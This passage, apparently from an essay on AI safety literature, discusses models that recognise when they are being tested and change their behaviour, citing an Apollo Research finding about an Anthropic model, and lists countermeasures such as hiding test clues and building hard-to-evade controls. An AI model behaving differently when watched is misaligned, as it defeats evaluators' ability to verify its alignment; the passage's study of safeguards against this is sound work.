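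The document also contains an omission similar to one in "Concrete Problems". Some recent models can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that one of Anthropic's models commented so often on being tested that Apollo's tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of whether it was aligned. "Concrete Problems" identifies the same weakness in its trip wires. Casper and Mindermann suggest removing the clues that give a test away, designing tests that are harder to game, watching for suspicious behaviour during the test, and building controls that a model would struggle to evade. They don't mention looking inside the model here, although interpretability is on their own list some twenty pages later. Its absence from the discussion of trip wires in "Concrete Problems" may mean just as little.
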